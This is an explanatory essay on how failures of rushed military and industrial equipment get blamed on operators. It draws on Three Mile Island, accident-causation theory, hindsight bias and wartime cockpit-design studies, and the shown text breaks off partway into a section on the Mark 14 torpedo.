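# Blaming operators for defects in rushed military equipment

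## Why equipment failures are blamed on the people using the equipment

Military equipment rushed into service sometimes fails, and officials have often blamed the first failures on the people using it. They have said that the crew set the weapon wrongly, the soldier did not clean it, the pilot misjudged the landing, or the welder did poor work. Sometimes the officials were right, but in several well-documented cases later tests traced the failures to the equipment. While users are wrongly blamed, nobody repairs the equipment, and it keeps failing.

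These cases tend to follow the same sequence. A war or a deadline pushes a new design into production. To save time or money, its makers and buyers cut the tests or run them in milder conditions than those of real use. When the equipment fails in the field, officials who believe the design is sound look for what the user did wrong, and usually find something. Months or years later, somebody tests the equipment the way it is used in the field and finds a defect. The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, the M16 rifle and the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War each went through some version of this sequence.

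Cutting the tests leaves the defect in place, and it also means that a user in trouble, instead of an engineer with instruments, is the first to encounter it. Much of the evidence about the failure is then about what that user did.

### Operator error, design defect and latent condition

Here, an operator is anyone who uses or maintains the equipment. In the shipyards, the term also includes the welders who build it. An operator error is an action or omission by an operator that departs from what the task required and contributes to a failure. For example, an army might buy a portable generator in a hurry. According to the manual, soldiers must switch it off and let it cool before refuelling. If a soldier refuels it hot, and fuel splashes on the exhaust and the generator burns, the soldier has made an operator error.

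Now suppose that the designers put the filler cap directly above the exhaust pipe, where the heat will light spilled fuel even if the soldier has waited the full ten minutes. That is a design defect, a fault in the equipment's specification, so it is present however well anyone builds or uses the equipment. Suppose also that a training officer, short of time, dropped the refuelling lesson from the course the previous spring. The missing lesson is a latent condition, a weakness that designers, managers or suppliers create beforehand and that does harm only when something else triggers it.

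A single generator fire can have several causes. An investigator who writes "soldier refuelled a hot engine" may be correct, but if the filler cap was badly placed and nobody moves it, the next generator will probably burn as well. Misattribution, or assigning a failure to the wrong cause, can also mean wrongly blaming the machine. If the filler cap was in a sensible place and the soldier was smoking, redesigning the generator would waste the army's money.

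Calling something an operator error requires judgement as well as observation. Massaiu (2006) pointed out in *Human error and models of behaviour* that an action counts as an error only against some standard of correct performance, and that the same action can be exemplary in one situation and a gross mistake in another. The standard for running a generator may be a line in its manual, but in an emergency nobody has seen before, there may be no agreed standard until investigators write one afterwards.

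### Three Mile Island

The accident that most shaped thinking about this was a civilian one, at Three Mile Island. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied organisations, had written a paper for the official inquiry. He used the accident to develop a theory in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, and set the theory out at length three years later in the book *Normal Accidents*.

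On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a fault that probably began in the water-purifying equipment set off a shutdown, and pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened as designed to release the pressure, but then stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's actual position. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the plant had added this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

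The operators cut back the emergency pumps that had started to force water into the reactor. Their instruments showed water rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the circuit, and they feared that it would fill completely, which can cause serious damage. No instrument showed the water level in the core. The water there was turning to steam, and the uncovered fuel overheated.

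Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, told a press conference two months after the accident that one valve had failed but that the actual cause was the operators' failure to follow correct procedures. The Kemeny Commission, appointed by President Carter, agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident". It found that the operators' training for serious accidents was greatly deficient, and that the written procedures were confusing enough to lead a reader to do what the operators did. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

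They also found that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had warned the company about the problem 13 months before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had cut back the emergency pumps in the same way. That plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and its crew found the valve in time. The engineer urged the company in the strongest terms to send every plant clear instructions, but no new instructions went out.

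In the substitution test, an investigator asks whether another person with the same training, in the same position, would probably have made the same mistake. Davis-Besse was in effect a natural trial of this test, because another crew had made the same mistake there. Some of the company's own experts might have made it too. Perrow reports that the engineer's memo stalled partly because they feared that leaving the pumps on would make the pressuriser go solid, which was the same fear the operators had.

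The commissioners called inappropriate operator action the major factor that made the accident serious, but they also listed the deficiencies behind it and said these made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". Perrow thought they had blamed everyone but most particularly the operators, which is a little harsh. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, more bluntly attributed the errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, and found no deficiency in the operators themselves.

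### Normal accidents

Perrow's explanation rests on two properties of a system, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly alters the others.

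Three Mile Island had both complex interactions and tight coupling. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators could not rely on its drain pipe readings to show that it was now wide open. Coupling was tight because the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 minutes in the rival designs that Perrow cites. This left the operators very little time to work out what was wrong.

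Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small and ordinary failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot follow while it is happening. He called this a normal accident because it comes from the nature of the system, not because it is frequent. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion in the book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

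Perrow concluded from this theory that most operator errors in such accidents are "retrospective errors", decisions that count as errors only once the outcome is known. One operator at Three Mile Island saw a sudden spike in pressure and dismissed it as a possible instrument fault, which was reasonable because instruments really were faulty that morning. Operators also had to decide whether to cut back the pumps before anyone could know that doing so was wrong, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed with this in his testimony. Perrow also saw a bias in which departures from the manual get noticed. Operators presumably depart from it fairly often, but nobody notices or gives them credit when this works, while investigators see the departures that came before an accident. As a result, a manual can be wrong for years without anyone finding out.

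Perrow concluded that no amount of training or design could prevent accidents of this kind, and that society should do without some high-risk systems. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks he gave up too soon. In the 2011 paper, Dulac and colleagues accept his two properties and his point that back-up devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. (At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.) They object that back-up was the only engineering remedy he considered, and that it is among the least effective. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, loosen the links between its parts, or shape two connectors so that nobody can join the wrong pair.

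The evidence from Three Mile Island mostly supports Leveson. An article from the American Nuclear Society describes omissions in the plant's design that neither the utilities nor the regulator noticed on review. Nobody had told the relief valve's maker that the valve had to be able to close after exposure to accident loads. The safety analysis left out very small leaks, and a stuck relief valve affected the plant quite differently from the leaks the analysts had studied. According to the article, correcting just one of the omissions would have prevented the accident. The Kemeny commissioners also thought a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

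If Perrow is right that nobody could have prevented the accident, neither the designers nor the operators are to blame. In Leveson's view, the designers could have done better, and somebody should find out why they didn't.

### Where the search for causes stops

Many investigators now use terms from the British psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he defined active failures as errors and violations that have an immediate bad effect, usually made by people at the controls. Latent failures are earlier decisions or actions whose damage may not appear for a long time, until an active failure, a technical fault or some unusual condition triggers it. Reason, who later preferred the term "latent conditions", compared latent failures to pathogens that a body carries for years before it falls ill. He thought that operators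 were rarely the main instigators of a disaster and more often triggered weaknesses that other people had created.

Reason also noticed that automation left operators spending most of their time monitoring, increasingly remote from the processes they nominally governed, and that elaborate safety systems made the plant harder for them to understand. When the plant failed, they were still the ones on duty. Madeleine Elish later coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over.

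An investigator works backwards from the wreck and so tends to meet the active failure first. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued in 1990 that a chain of causes has no natural end. The pilot's action can be traced to his training, the training to a budget, and so on. Analysts therefore stop for practical reasons. They run out of evidence, or they reach an event that is familiar enough to pass as an explanation, or one they know how to remedy. A human slip is familiar and can be recognised without a laboratory, and the operator can be retrained, warned or replaced. A fault that appears only in hard frost, in one batch, with one kind of lubricant, is less familiar, harder to recognise and harder to remedy. In 1999, Rasmussen observed that the "root cause" in accident findings was still typically an error by a pilot, a process operator or a train driver.

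David Woods and Richard Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search for an accident's cause tends to end at the closest person or group who could have acted differently. This criterion excludes almost nobody, because someone near the accident could nearly always have done something else, whether or not the equipment was sound.

Sometimes the records are misleading. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors caused by bad design, describes a device that mishandles a user's correction of a mistyped entry. The log then shows the mishandled entry as though the user had asked for it, so an investigator who trusts the log will attribute the device's error to the operator.

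### Hindsight

Investigators also know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to judge it as more foreseeable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff measured this hindsight bias in three experiments with students at Israeli universities (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper).

In Fischhoff's first experiment, about 370 students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One account described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups read it with an extra final sentence that reported a different outcome to each group, so three of them read a false ending. Students who saw no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, compared with 57.2 per cent for those who read that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such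 comparisons across the different accounts. In all 24, reporting an outcome raised the estimate of its likelihood, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. One line in the account said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who saw no ending rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for those who believed the British had won and 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A warning light probably also seems more relevant to people who know that a crash followed.

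The other two experiments more closely resemble the work of an inquiry. Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending credited these strangers with 8.7 points more foresight than those who had not. Anyone who asks what a crew should have foreseen is attempting the same task. The Kemeny commissioners made this kind of judgement about the operators when they used the phrase "should have known", which Perrow picked out.

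It is uncertain how far this applies to real inquiries. Fischhoff's students had 20 to 30 minutes and a paragraph of text, while accident investigators have months and physical evidence. He allowed that some revision after the event can be reasonable, since people may learn something from an outcome about the situation that produced it. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Replications in 2024 and 2025 failed. The bias is probably real, but the ten-percentage-point figure is not a reliable measure of its effect on a board of inquiry.

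### What an organisation saves by blaming a person

The mistakes described so far are ones that honest investigators can make. But investigators also work for or report to someone, and some of their possible findings are much more expensive than others.

Perrow ranked accidents by how acceptable they are to the system's owners. Owners most prefer a "unique" accident, such as an earthquake, for which nobody is liable. Next comes a "discrete" accident, in which one part broke or one person slipped. Somebody may have to pay a limited sum, but the fault looks correctable and the system stays in operation. Owners resist any finding that the system will go on producing accidents, because they would be admitting liability and more accidents to come. At its press conference, Babcock & Wilcox presented the Three Mile Island accident as a discrete one. The company also changed its design after the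 accident so that the reactor would shut down whenever the turbine did. The original design had let utilities keep the reactor running and avoid expensive idle time. In testimony, a company official was reluctant to say that the change pointed to any problem with the original design.

With rushed military equipment, the difference in difficulty between correcting an operator and fixing a design is even greater. An operator's mistake can be handled with a reprimand or a new pamphlet, but a design fault means the service has to modify every example it has already issued, perhaps stop production, argue with the contractor about who pays, and explain who approved the equipment. Meanwhile, troops go without it. An official can weigh all this sincerely and decide that he needs far more proof of a defect than of a mistake.

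People who blame operators for equipment failures may sincerely believe what they say. Reason described how managers who receive bad news about safety tend to attribute it to careless or incompetent operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety devices and procedures they have put in place. He thought this reaction was understandable but stopped them from finding the real remedy. He also explained why production tends to win when it competes with safety. Managers get quick, clear feedback on output, while information about safety is intermittent, often misleading, and may be compelling only after a disaster. In wartime, monthly delivery targets can only make this imbalance worse.

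The habit of blaming workers can persist through an enormous number of accidents. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells Leveson's example from the American railways. In seven years of the late nineteenth century, coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 workers and disabled 170,000, and railway managers attributed this to worker error. It ended when the government outlawed coupling by hand. Some of the workers were surely careless, but a task that harmed so many people would have been dangerous even for the most careful workforce.

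### Where the 60 to 80 per cent comes from

Many people defend blaming operators by saying that human error causes 60 to 80 per cent of accidents, or 70 to 80, or 90. If that were right in the sense they intend, it would be sensible to suspect the operator first.

One early and much repeated American figure comes from H. W. Heinrich, who wrote in a 1931 book on accident prevention that "unsafe acts of persons" caused 88 per cent of accidents, as Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts. Safety specialists still argue about that figure, but similar ones appear elsewhere. The Open University's course material *Human error* cites Heinrich for a figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and *Human Factor Analysis (HFA) Based on a Complex Network*, a 2022 paper on gas explosions, gives 70 to 80 per cent for major accidents in high-risk industries. Perrow's 1984 book also contains the 60 to 80 per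 cent range, but as the share of accidents that people attribute to operators. He was describing the habit of blaming operators, so readers who quote the range as the share of accidents that operators cause reverse his meaning.

Estimates of the share of incidents caused by human error vary widely. Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human reliability, reviewed surveys of incidents from 1960 to 1990 and found estimates from about 20 to about 80 per cent. Massaiu, who reports the review, gives several reasons for the variation. Some surveys counted only operators' errors, while others included those of designers, maintenance staff and managers. The surveys also covered different industries, and even within one industry and one kind of job, researchers did not agree on what "human error" meant.

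Reason's 1990 paper shows how much the share of failures attributed to human error depends on how the term is defined. He used an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, that identified 387 root causes in 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. If human error means anything that people did, including design and manufacture, it accounts for at least 92 per cent of these causes. The analysts' own category of "human performance problems" accounts for 52 per cent. Reason estimated that operators initiated about 8 per cent.

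The common road-safety claim that driver error causes 94 per cent of crashes has a similar weakness. It comes from a US government survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Autocar checked the definitions and found that the researchers had looked for a "critical reason", meaning the last event in the causal chain. That event is usually something the driver did, even when the brakes are poor or the junction is badly laid out. Green argues in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* that such numbers grossly inflate the contribution of human error.

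Percentages of this kind also mislead because an accident can depend on several causes at once. Three Mile Island would not have been a serious accident without both a stuck valve and operators who cut back the pumps, so an analyst could fairly attribute it 100 per cent to equipment failure and 100 per cent to human error. The surveys also count only failures, so they cannot show who is responsible when things go right, a question Hollnagel (2015) raises. If the people who appear in 80 per cent of the accidents also prevent a great many others, removing them would make matters worse.

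The figures are still useful. In the nuclear data, analysts found deficient procedures or documentation in 43 per cent of the human performance problems and failure to follow procedures in 16 per cent. A manager who reads that has reason to rewrite the manuals before disciplining anyone for ignoring them. If the same people use the same definitions every year, their counts can also show a trend. But an investigator cannot use such counts to determine whether the operator or the equipment caused a particular failure.

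### The case for holding operators responsible

Operators do make mistakes, some of them bad, so an investigator determined to clear the crew will get some cases wrong too. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, someone carried out a routine test and left two valves closed that should have been open. The plant's design didn't force that mistake. Perrow called it the most blatant operator error of the accident, though apparently not an important cause, and said that such things simply happen in a plant with one or two thousand valves.

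Training is also often the quickest remedy, which may be reason enough for an army in the field to choose it. A redesign takes months, while a corrected instruction takes days and can save lives in the meantime. Three Mile Island supports this argument more than critics of "operator error" usually admit. Before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wanted to send out an instruction to leave the emergency pumps running, and the accident would have stayed small if the operators had done so. Afterward, the company quickly sent the warning to every plant that used the equipment. But Perrow adds that several months later the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the final version ended up closer to the old one. Training also does little to prevent slips. As Nuclear Engineering International explains, people who make a slip already know what to do and intend to do it, so only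 a change in the design or the method of work will help.

Recklessness is a harder case for critics of blaming operators. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason writes that routine rule-breaking flourishes where procedures are clumsy and the organisation rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. His example is the muddy track across a park, where people have ignored the architect's path and taken the short way to the bus stop. The track suggests both that the path was in the wrong place and that nobody was keeping people off the grass. Someone who cares about discipline can fairly insist on the second point, because when a short cut can kill other people, the organisation needs to enforce the rules without waiting for better procedures.

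In *The Field Guide*, Sidney Dekker (2017), a former pilot and well-known critic of blame, attacks what he calls the "bad apple theory", the belief that an organisation can fix its human error problem by removing a few unreliable people. He argues that an inquiry should begin with the error, and that investigators should reconstruct what the people involved could see and were trying to do until the action makes sense, then change whatever made it seem sensible.

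Dominic Cooper, writing in the safety magazine SHP, argues that if forces in the system cause every error, as he takes Rasmussen and Hollnagel to hold, then nobody should answer for any of them. This is a serious worry. The pressures that excuse the soldier will also excuse the manager who cut his training, who had a budget and a deadline, and the minister who set the deadline. Excusing everyone is of little use to the families of the dead, or to a commander who has to decide whether a man should fly again.

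The substitution test offers a partial compromise between the two positions. If most people with the same training would have done the same thing, punishing one of them will not protect the next crew. If hardly anyone would have done it, it is reasonable to look at the individual. But the test fails when a whole unit has picked up a dangerous habit, because everyone in the unit would have done the same and so everyone passes. It also cannot show whether the equipment was defective, which it may have been even if the operator acted foolishly.

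Dekker's practical argument against punishment holds up even if one rejects the rest of his view. Operators threatened with punishment learn to avoid getting caught, and one way to do that is to stop reporting problems. Most organisations can survive some underreporting, but if the makers skipped the tests, operators' reports may be the only sign of a defect.

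## Asking operators what happened and looking for repeated mistakes: cockpit controls in the 1940s

An investigator can learn little about a cockpit from one pilot's mistake. But if many trained pilots describe the same mistake, something about the cockpit or the training is probably causing it. An inquiry can therefore start by asking many operators what has gone wrong for them and looking for repeated mistakes.

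Just after the Second World War, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones asked pilots about their mistakes with cockpit controls and looked for ones that recurred. They were working for the US Army Air Forces at Wright Field, an engineering centre in Ohio, where Fitts, a psychologist, ran the Psychology Branch and Jones was a captain on his staff. The air force had lost more than half as many pilots in training accidents as in combat, according to *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper article from soon after the war. Haste was partly responsible. Fitts (1947) wrote in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* that the race to produce new weapons and train men to use them had inevitably led to many cases where the man and the machine did not work well together.

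Fitts and Jones published two reports in 1947, one on 460 errors in using aircraft controls and one on 270 errors in reading instruments. Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* quotes their objection to the usual division of labour, in which engineers dealt with accidents caused by broken equipment, and the people in charge of selection and training dealt with accidents caused by pilots' errors. Under that arrangement, nobody was responsible for asking whether the equipment had led to the pilot's error.

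### How they collected the accounts

Fitts and Jones began late in 1945 with a list of seven questions (*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, 1947). One asked the pilot to "describe in detail some error which you have made" in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions, or to describe such an error that the pilot had watched someone else make. Another asked about errors in using controls.

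Fitts, Jones and their colleagues interviewed 50 pilots one at a time. Each pilot got the list a day or so in advance, and a wire recorder ran throughout. The interviewers spoke only when an account was unclear or lacked detail. They then interviewed another 50 pilots in small groups and collected written answers from serving pilots and from former pilots at universities. Of the 524 forms that came back, 187 described a mistake with an instrument. All the accounts were anonymous, and Fitts and Jones accepted only detailed, factual descriptions from an eyewitness or the pilot who made the error.

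Anonymity matters in an air force, where a pilot who admits to wrecking an aircraft may lose his job. The wording of the question probably also made pilots more willing to admit mistakes, because it assumed that all of them had made some. It also asked for a particular event. Investigators can compare accounts of which lever each pilot reached for, but can do much less with general complaints that the cockpit is confusing.

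### Errors with controls

The newspaper article evidently describes the study of 460 control errors, although it does not name the researchers. It reports that in half the errors, the pilot operated the wrong control. Fitts and Jones called these substitution errors. In nearly a fifth, the pilot moved the right control too far, not far enough or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth he forgot to do something. In the rest, a little over a tenth, he moved a control the wrong way, moved it unintentionally or could not reach it.

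About a fifth of all the mistakes involved the handles that governed engine power. A pilot had to move four handles in a fixed order to increase power and in reverse order to reduce it, but few aircraft had the handles arranged in that order. In one mistake in eight, which would be nearly 60 of the 460 accounts, the pilot confused the controls for the wheels and the flaps. Flaps are hinged surfaces on the wing that a pilot lowers for landing and raises afterwards.

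In one case the pilot identified the design defect himself. Fitts prints his account of a B-29 bomber flight on which the number-one engine began backfiring two hours out from Newfoundland. The flight engineer, hurrying to fix it, shut down number four instead. The pilot called the engineer a "green man" who got excited, but he believed the mistake happened because the engineer's seat faced the tail. Engines are numbered from the left of someone facing forward, so number one was on the engineer's right, but its control was on his left. A more experienced man might have coped, but the layout made the mistake more likely.

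According to Walsh, Fitts and Jones proposed changes including standard layouts, simpler controls, handles arranged in order of use, and interlocks, which block a control when moving it would be dangerous. Robert Garrett, the chief pilot of the Civil Aeronautics Board, wanted one standard cockpit for military, commercial and private aircraft, but he also wanted more training. Fitts thought that small design changes often improved performance much more than months of intensive training.

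Flach, Larish and Weinstein (1989), in *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error*, adapted the original questions for drivers and computer users. They found that the categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors.

### Errors with instruments

The most common single error in the instrument study was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. Thirty-six pilots described it, accounting for 13 per cent of the errors reported. The standard altimeter had three pointers on a dial less than three inches across, because one pointer could not show heights up to about 40,000 feet in 20-foot steps. Pilots mostly misread one of the two pointers that showed thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and they usually thought they were higher than they were. One B-29 pilot practising night landings flew his approach 1,000 feet too low and hit a field short of the runway.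 The aircraft bounced, kept flying and landed with a ruined nose wheel.

A repeated error of exactly 1,000 feet suggests a fault in the way the dial shows thousands. If these pilots had just been inattentive, they would presumably have been wrong by 300 or 700 feet as well.

Pilots also often read an instrument backwards, so that their correction made matters worse. These reversals made up 17 per cent of the errors, and many involved the artificial horizon, whose bar stays level with the real horizon as the aircraft tilts. To someone in the cockpit, the bar seems to tilt the opposite way from the aircraft. Pilots mistook the bar for the aircraft and steepened a turn they meant to end. The turn needle moved the same way as the aircraft. In experiments, Melvin Warrick, a colleague at Wright Field, found that people sometimes did about equally well with either convention when every instrument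 followed it, but made many errors when they had to switch rapidly between the two. The defect was in combining instruments that might each have been acceptable alone.

### Chapanis and the landing-gear lever

Alphonse Chapanis had already looked into why crews confused the flap and wheel controls during the war, when he was the only psychologist at Wright Field. Roscoe (1997) tells the story in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, a history based largely on his own recollections and letters. In 1943 the air forces asked Chapanis why crews of P-47 fighters and B-17 and B-25 bombers so often raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. He noticed that the two controls were side by side and were either identical switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport the controls were apart and worked in quite different ways, and its copilots never made the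 mistake.

This comparison is better evidence that the cockpit was at fault than many accounts from bomber crews alone, because it includes a cockpit where the mistake did not happen. C-47 crews do not seem to have been unusually careful, since the instrument study included 34 errors in C-47s, more than in any other type except the AT-6 trainer. But a transport crew may have been less tired than a bomber crew returning from a raid, and Roscoe does not give the number of landings or accidents for either group.

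Chapanis's remedy was shape coding, giving each control a distinct shape so that the operator can recognise it by touch. Mechanics could not easily move the controls in aircraft already in service, but they could change the ends. They put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the landing-gear control and a wedge, shaped roughly like a flap, on the flap control. Pilots could then use the shape to remember what each control did.

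Joseph Weitz, another air forces psychologist, tested coding in experiments that Fitts included in his 1947 volume. People watched a pair of coloured lights and pulled one of four handles according to how the lights were arranged. After eight one-minute trials, Weitz changed the positions of the correct handles. Over the next eight trials, people whose handles differed in shape and colour made about 10 errors on average, compared with 33 for people whose handles were all alike. These people could see the handles, but a pilot who is landing has to look at the runway. For that pilot, a more relevant finding is that people wearing ordinary flying gloves can tell at least ten shapes apart by touch, as Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) reported in *Lectures on Men and Machines*.

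### Did the accidents stop?

Popular accounts say the change largely or completely solved the problem. Hall, in *Pilot Error, Chapanis and The Shape of Things to Come*, writes that "Accidents dropped to zero overnight" but gives no figures. Walsh writes more cautiously that the change virtually eliminated the confusion in the B-17. Roscoe, writing more than fifty years later, says that the crews of modified aircraft stopped raising their wheels after landing, but he gives no figures either.

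Chapanis's own writing from the time does not support the claim. In lectures to naval officers in the spring of 1947, he and his colleagues treated the mistake as a current one. They expected the officers to know the phrase "I reached for my flaps and got my wheels", and explained that in some planes the two controls were close together and hard to tell apart. They then turned to shape coding, where a complete end to such accidents would have been the obvious example, but did not mention one. Fitts and Jones's pilots also often described the confusion, although some of their stories may date from before the modification.

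The claim that accidents fell to zero is therefore unsupported. The new knobs may well have helped, and Weitz's results make that plausible. Measuring how much they helped would require the number of these accidents per thousand landings, with and without them.

Civil pilots were still making this mistake in the 1970s. In 1980 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed all the accidents from 1975 to 1978 in which pilots had inadvertently retracted the landing gear. Its report, *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents*, found that Beech Bonanza and Baron types made up only a quarter of the light aircraft fleets it examined but had most of the accidents. In a letter that year, the NTSB listed four faults in the Bonanza and Baron cockpits: pilots could not tell the two knobs apart by feel, the controls were in nonstandard positions, a bar blocked the pilot's view and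 reach, and the landing-gear control had no guard or latch.

Investigators can easily miss this kind of pattern when they examine accidents one at a time. In June 2014 the pilot of a Beech 58 Baron raised the landing gear instead of the flaps while rolling down the runway. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's inadvertent retraction of the landing gear. That finding is accurate, but on its own it gives a reader no particular reason to look at the knobs. Investigators found the design problem in the 1980 review by comparing four years of accidents.

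### Would another pilot have done the same?

To apply the substitution test, an investigator has to reconstruct the situation as the operator met it, including what he could see and feel, how tired he was and how much time he had. The investigator can then ask several people with similar training what they would have done, preferably without telling them how it ended, to avoid hindsight bias.

The gear-and-flap mistake fails this test if the test is taken literally. Even in a B-17, most landings presumably ended with the wheels still down, so another pilot would probably have moved the right switch on any one landing. The literal test works better for decisions, such as the one at Three Mile Island to cut back the emergency pumps. For a slip of the hand, it is more useful to ask whether another trained pilot would have been about as likely to make the same slip.

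The surveys suggest that replacing a pilot who had mistakenly raised the wheels would probably have brought in someone with a similar weakness. Walsh reports that Fitts and Jones concluded that practically all pilots, "regardless of experience or skill", sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. In the instrument study, first pilots made 125 of the errors and cadets only 48. Some pilots did make more errors than others, according to the newspaper article. Chapanis and colleagues thought that many of the gear-and-flap errors were "just carelessness", but argued that designers should allow for carelessness because nobody can eliminate it.

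A mistake can pass the substitution test because of bad training, a latent condition that would affect everyone who took the course. Chapanis's comparison helps to rule out bad training because it covers different aircraft as well as different pilots. Crews from the same air force made the mistake in one kind of cockpit and not in another, so the cockpit is the more likely cause. Where no such comparison exists, investigators can sometimes create one by doing repeated runs with different users.

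### What the accounts leave out

Fitts and Jones relied on what volunteers remembered and chose to tell them. Pilots gave fewer usable answers about instruments than about controls. The researchers could not tell whether the pilots made fewer instrument errors, found them harder to remember and describe, or failed to notice them, as can happen when a pilot misreads a dial but lands safely.

The researchers also assumed from the start that many so-called pilot errors were due to design, and they sorted the accounts by the kind of difficulty the pilot had with the equipment. Someone who expected to find poor discipline might have sorted the same accounts differently. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, described surveys like these as ways to find and define problems that researchers would then study by experiment.

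The surveys did not count flights without errors. Pilots reported 140 instrument errors by day and 80 by night. Because pilots flew mostly by day, Fitts and Jones reasonably inferred that errors were more likely at night, but they could not say how much more likely without knowing the hours flown. The gear-and-flap mistake made up one in eight reported control errors, but it could have happened on one landing in five hundred or one in fifty thousand.

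Fitts and Jones surveyed survivors, so their results probably undercount the deadliest mistakes. Witnesses could report some fatal errors, but not those of a pilot who crashed into a hillside while flying alone. One survivor told Fitts and Jones that many pilots had died because they misread their altimeters while descending on dark nights.

A frequent error can be good evidence of a design defect, but its frequency in reports doesn't measure risk, which depends on how often the error happens per flight and how much harm it does. The 1,000-foot altimeter error and the gear-and-flap mistake each made up about an eighth of the reports in their surveys. Aviation Consumer's *Baron Crashes* found that pilots retracted the gear on the ground more often in Barons than in any other aircraft the magazine had reviewed, but that this caused expensive damage with virtually no risk of injury. The risk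 may have been higher in a heavy wartime bomber. Even so, a pilot who raises the wheels after landing is already on the runway, while one who misreads the altimeter may fly into the ground.

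## Testing the weapon under combat conditions: the Mark 14 torpedo

Unlike the pilots who told Fitts and Jones about pulling the wrong lever, and who could usually say what they had done, a submarine captain whose torpedo missed in 1942 often could not tell why. He had estimated the target's course, speed and distance through a periscope, and a bad estimate would make even a perfect torpedo miss. The torpedo then sank, so nobody could inspect it. American captains complained repeatedly about their main weapon, the Mark 14, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed it, suspected that the captains were at fault. Settling the argument took tests under service conditions, meaning the loads, temperatures, settings, supplies and users involved in real use.

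The Navy took years to design the Mark 14 but had little money for it. Work on the exploder started in 1922, and the Bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, began on the torpedo itself in 1930. According to the Naval Undersea Museum, Newport spent a total of about $200,000 developing the Mark 14 and two sister torpedoes, one for aircraft and one for destroyers, and hardly ever fired one with a live warhead. As war approached, the Navy rushed to build the Mark 14 in large numbers before it had found the torpedo's faults.

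### How the torpedo worked

The Mark 14 was 21 inches across and weighed about 3,000 pounds. Compressed air pushed it out of the submarine, and steam turbines then drove it at 46 knots for up to 4,500 yards. It also had a slower, longer-range setting that crews rarely used. A gyroscope kept it on course. Water pressure rises with depth, so a pressure-sensitive mechanism could control how deep the torpedo ran by moving its horizontal rudders until the pressure matched that of the depth the captain had set.

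The warhead held about a quarter of a ton of explosive and a 90-pound device, the Mark 6 exploder, that could detonate it in two ways. If the torpedo struck a hull, the jolt released a spring-driven firing pin, which hit a percussion cap and set off the charge. The exploder could also release the pin without contact, when a coil detected the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel ship.

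The magnetic feature was meant to set off the torpedo beneath a ship, because warships had become hard to sink from the side. Their builders had added armour and outer compartments that absorbed a torpedo's blast. An explosion a few feet under the keel could break a ship in two, so one torpedo might be enough to sink it.

### Three defects

The Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. F. J. Milford, in a history of American torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, traces this to two causes. The live warhead was heavier than the head that Newport used for calibration, and the depth mechanism measured pressure in the torpedo's tapering tail. Water flowing past the tail of a fast torpedo has a lower pressure than still water at the same depth, so the mechanism registered too little pressure and steered the torpedo down. This error grows with the square of the speed, which made it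 almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

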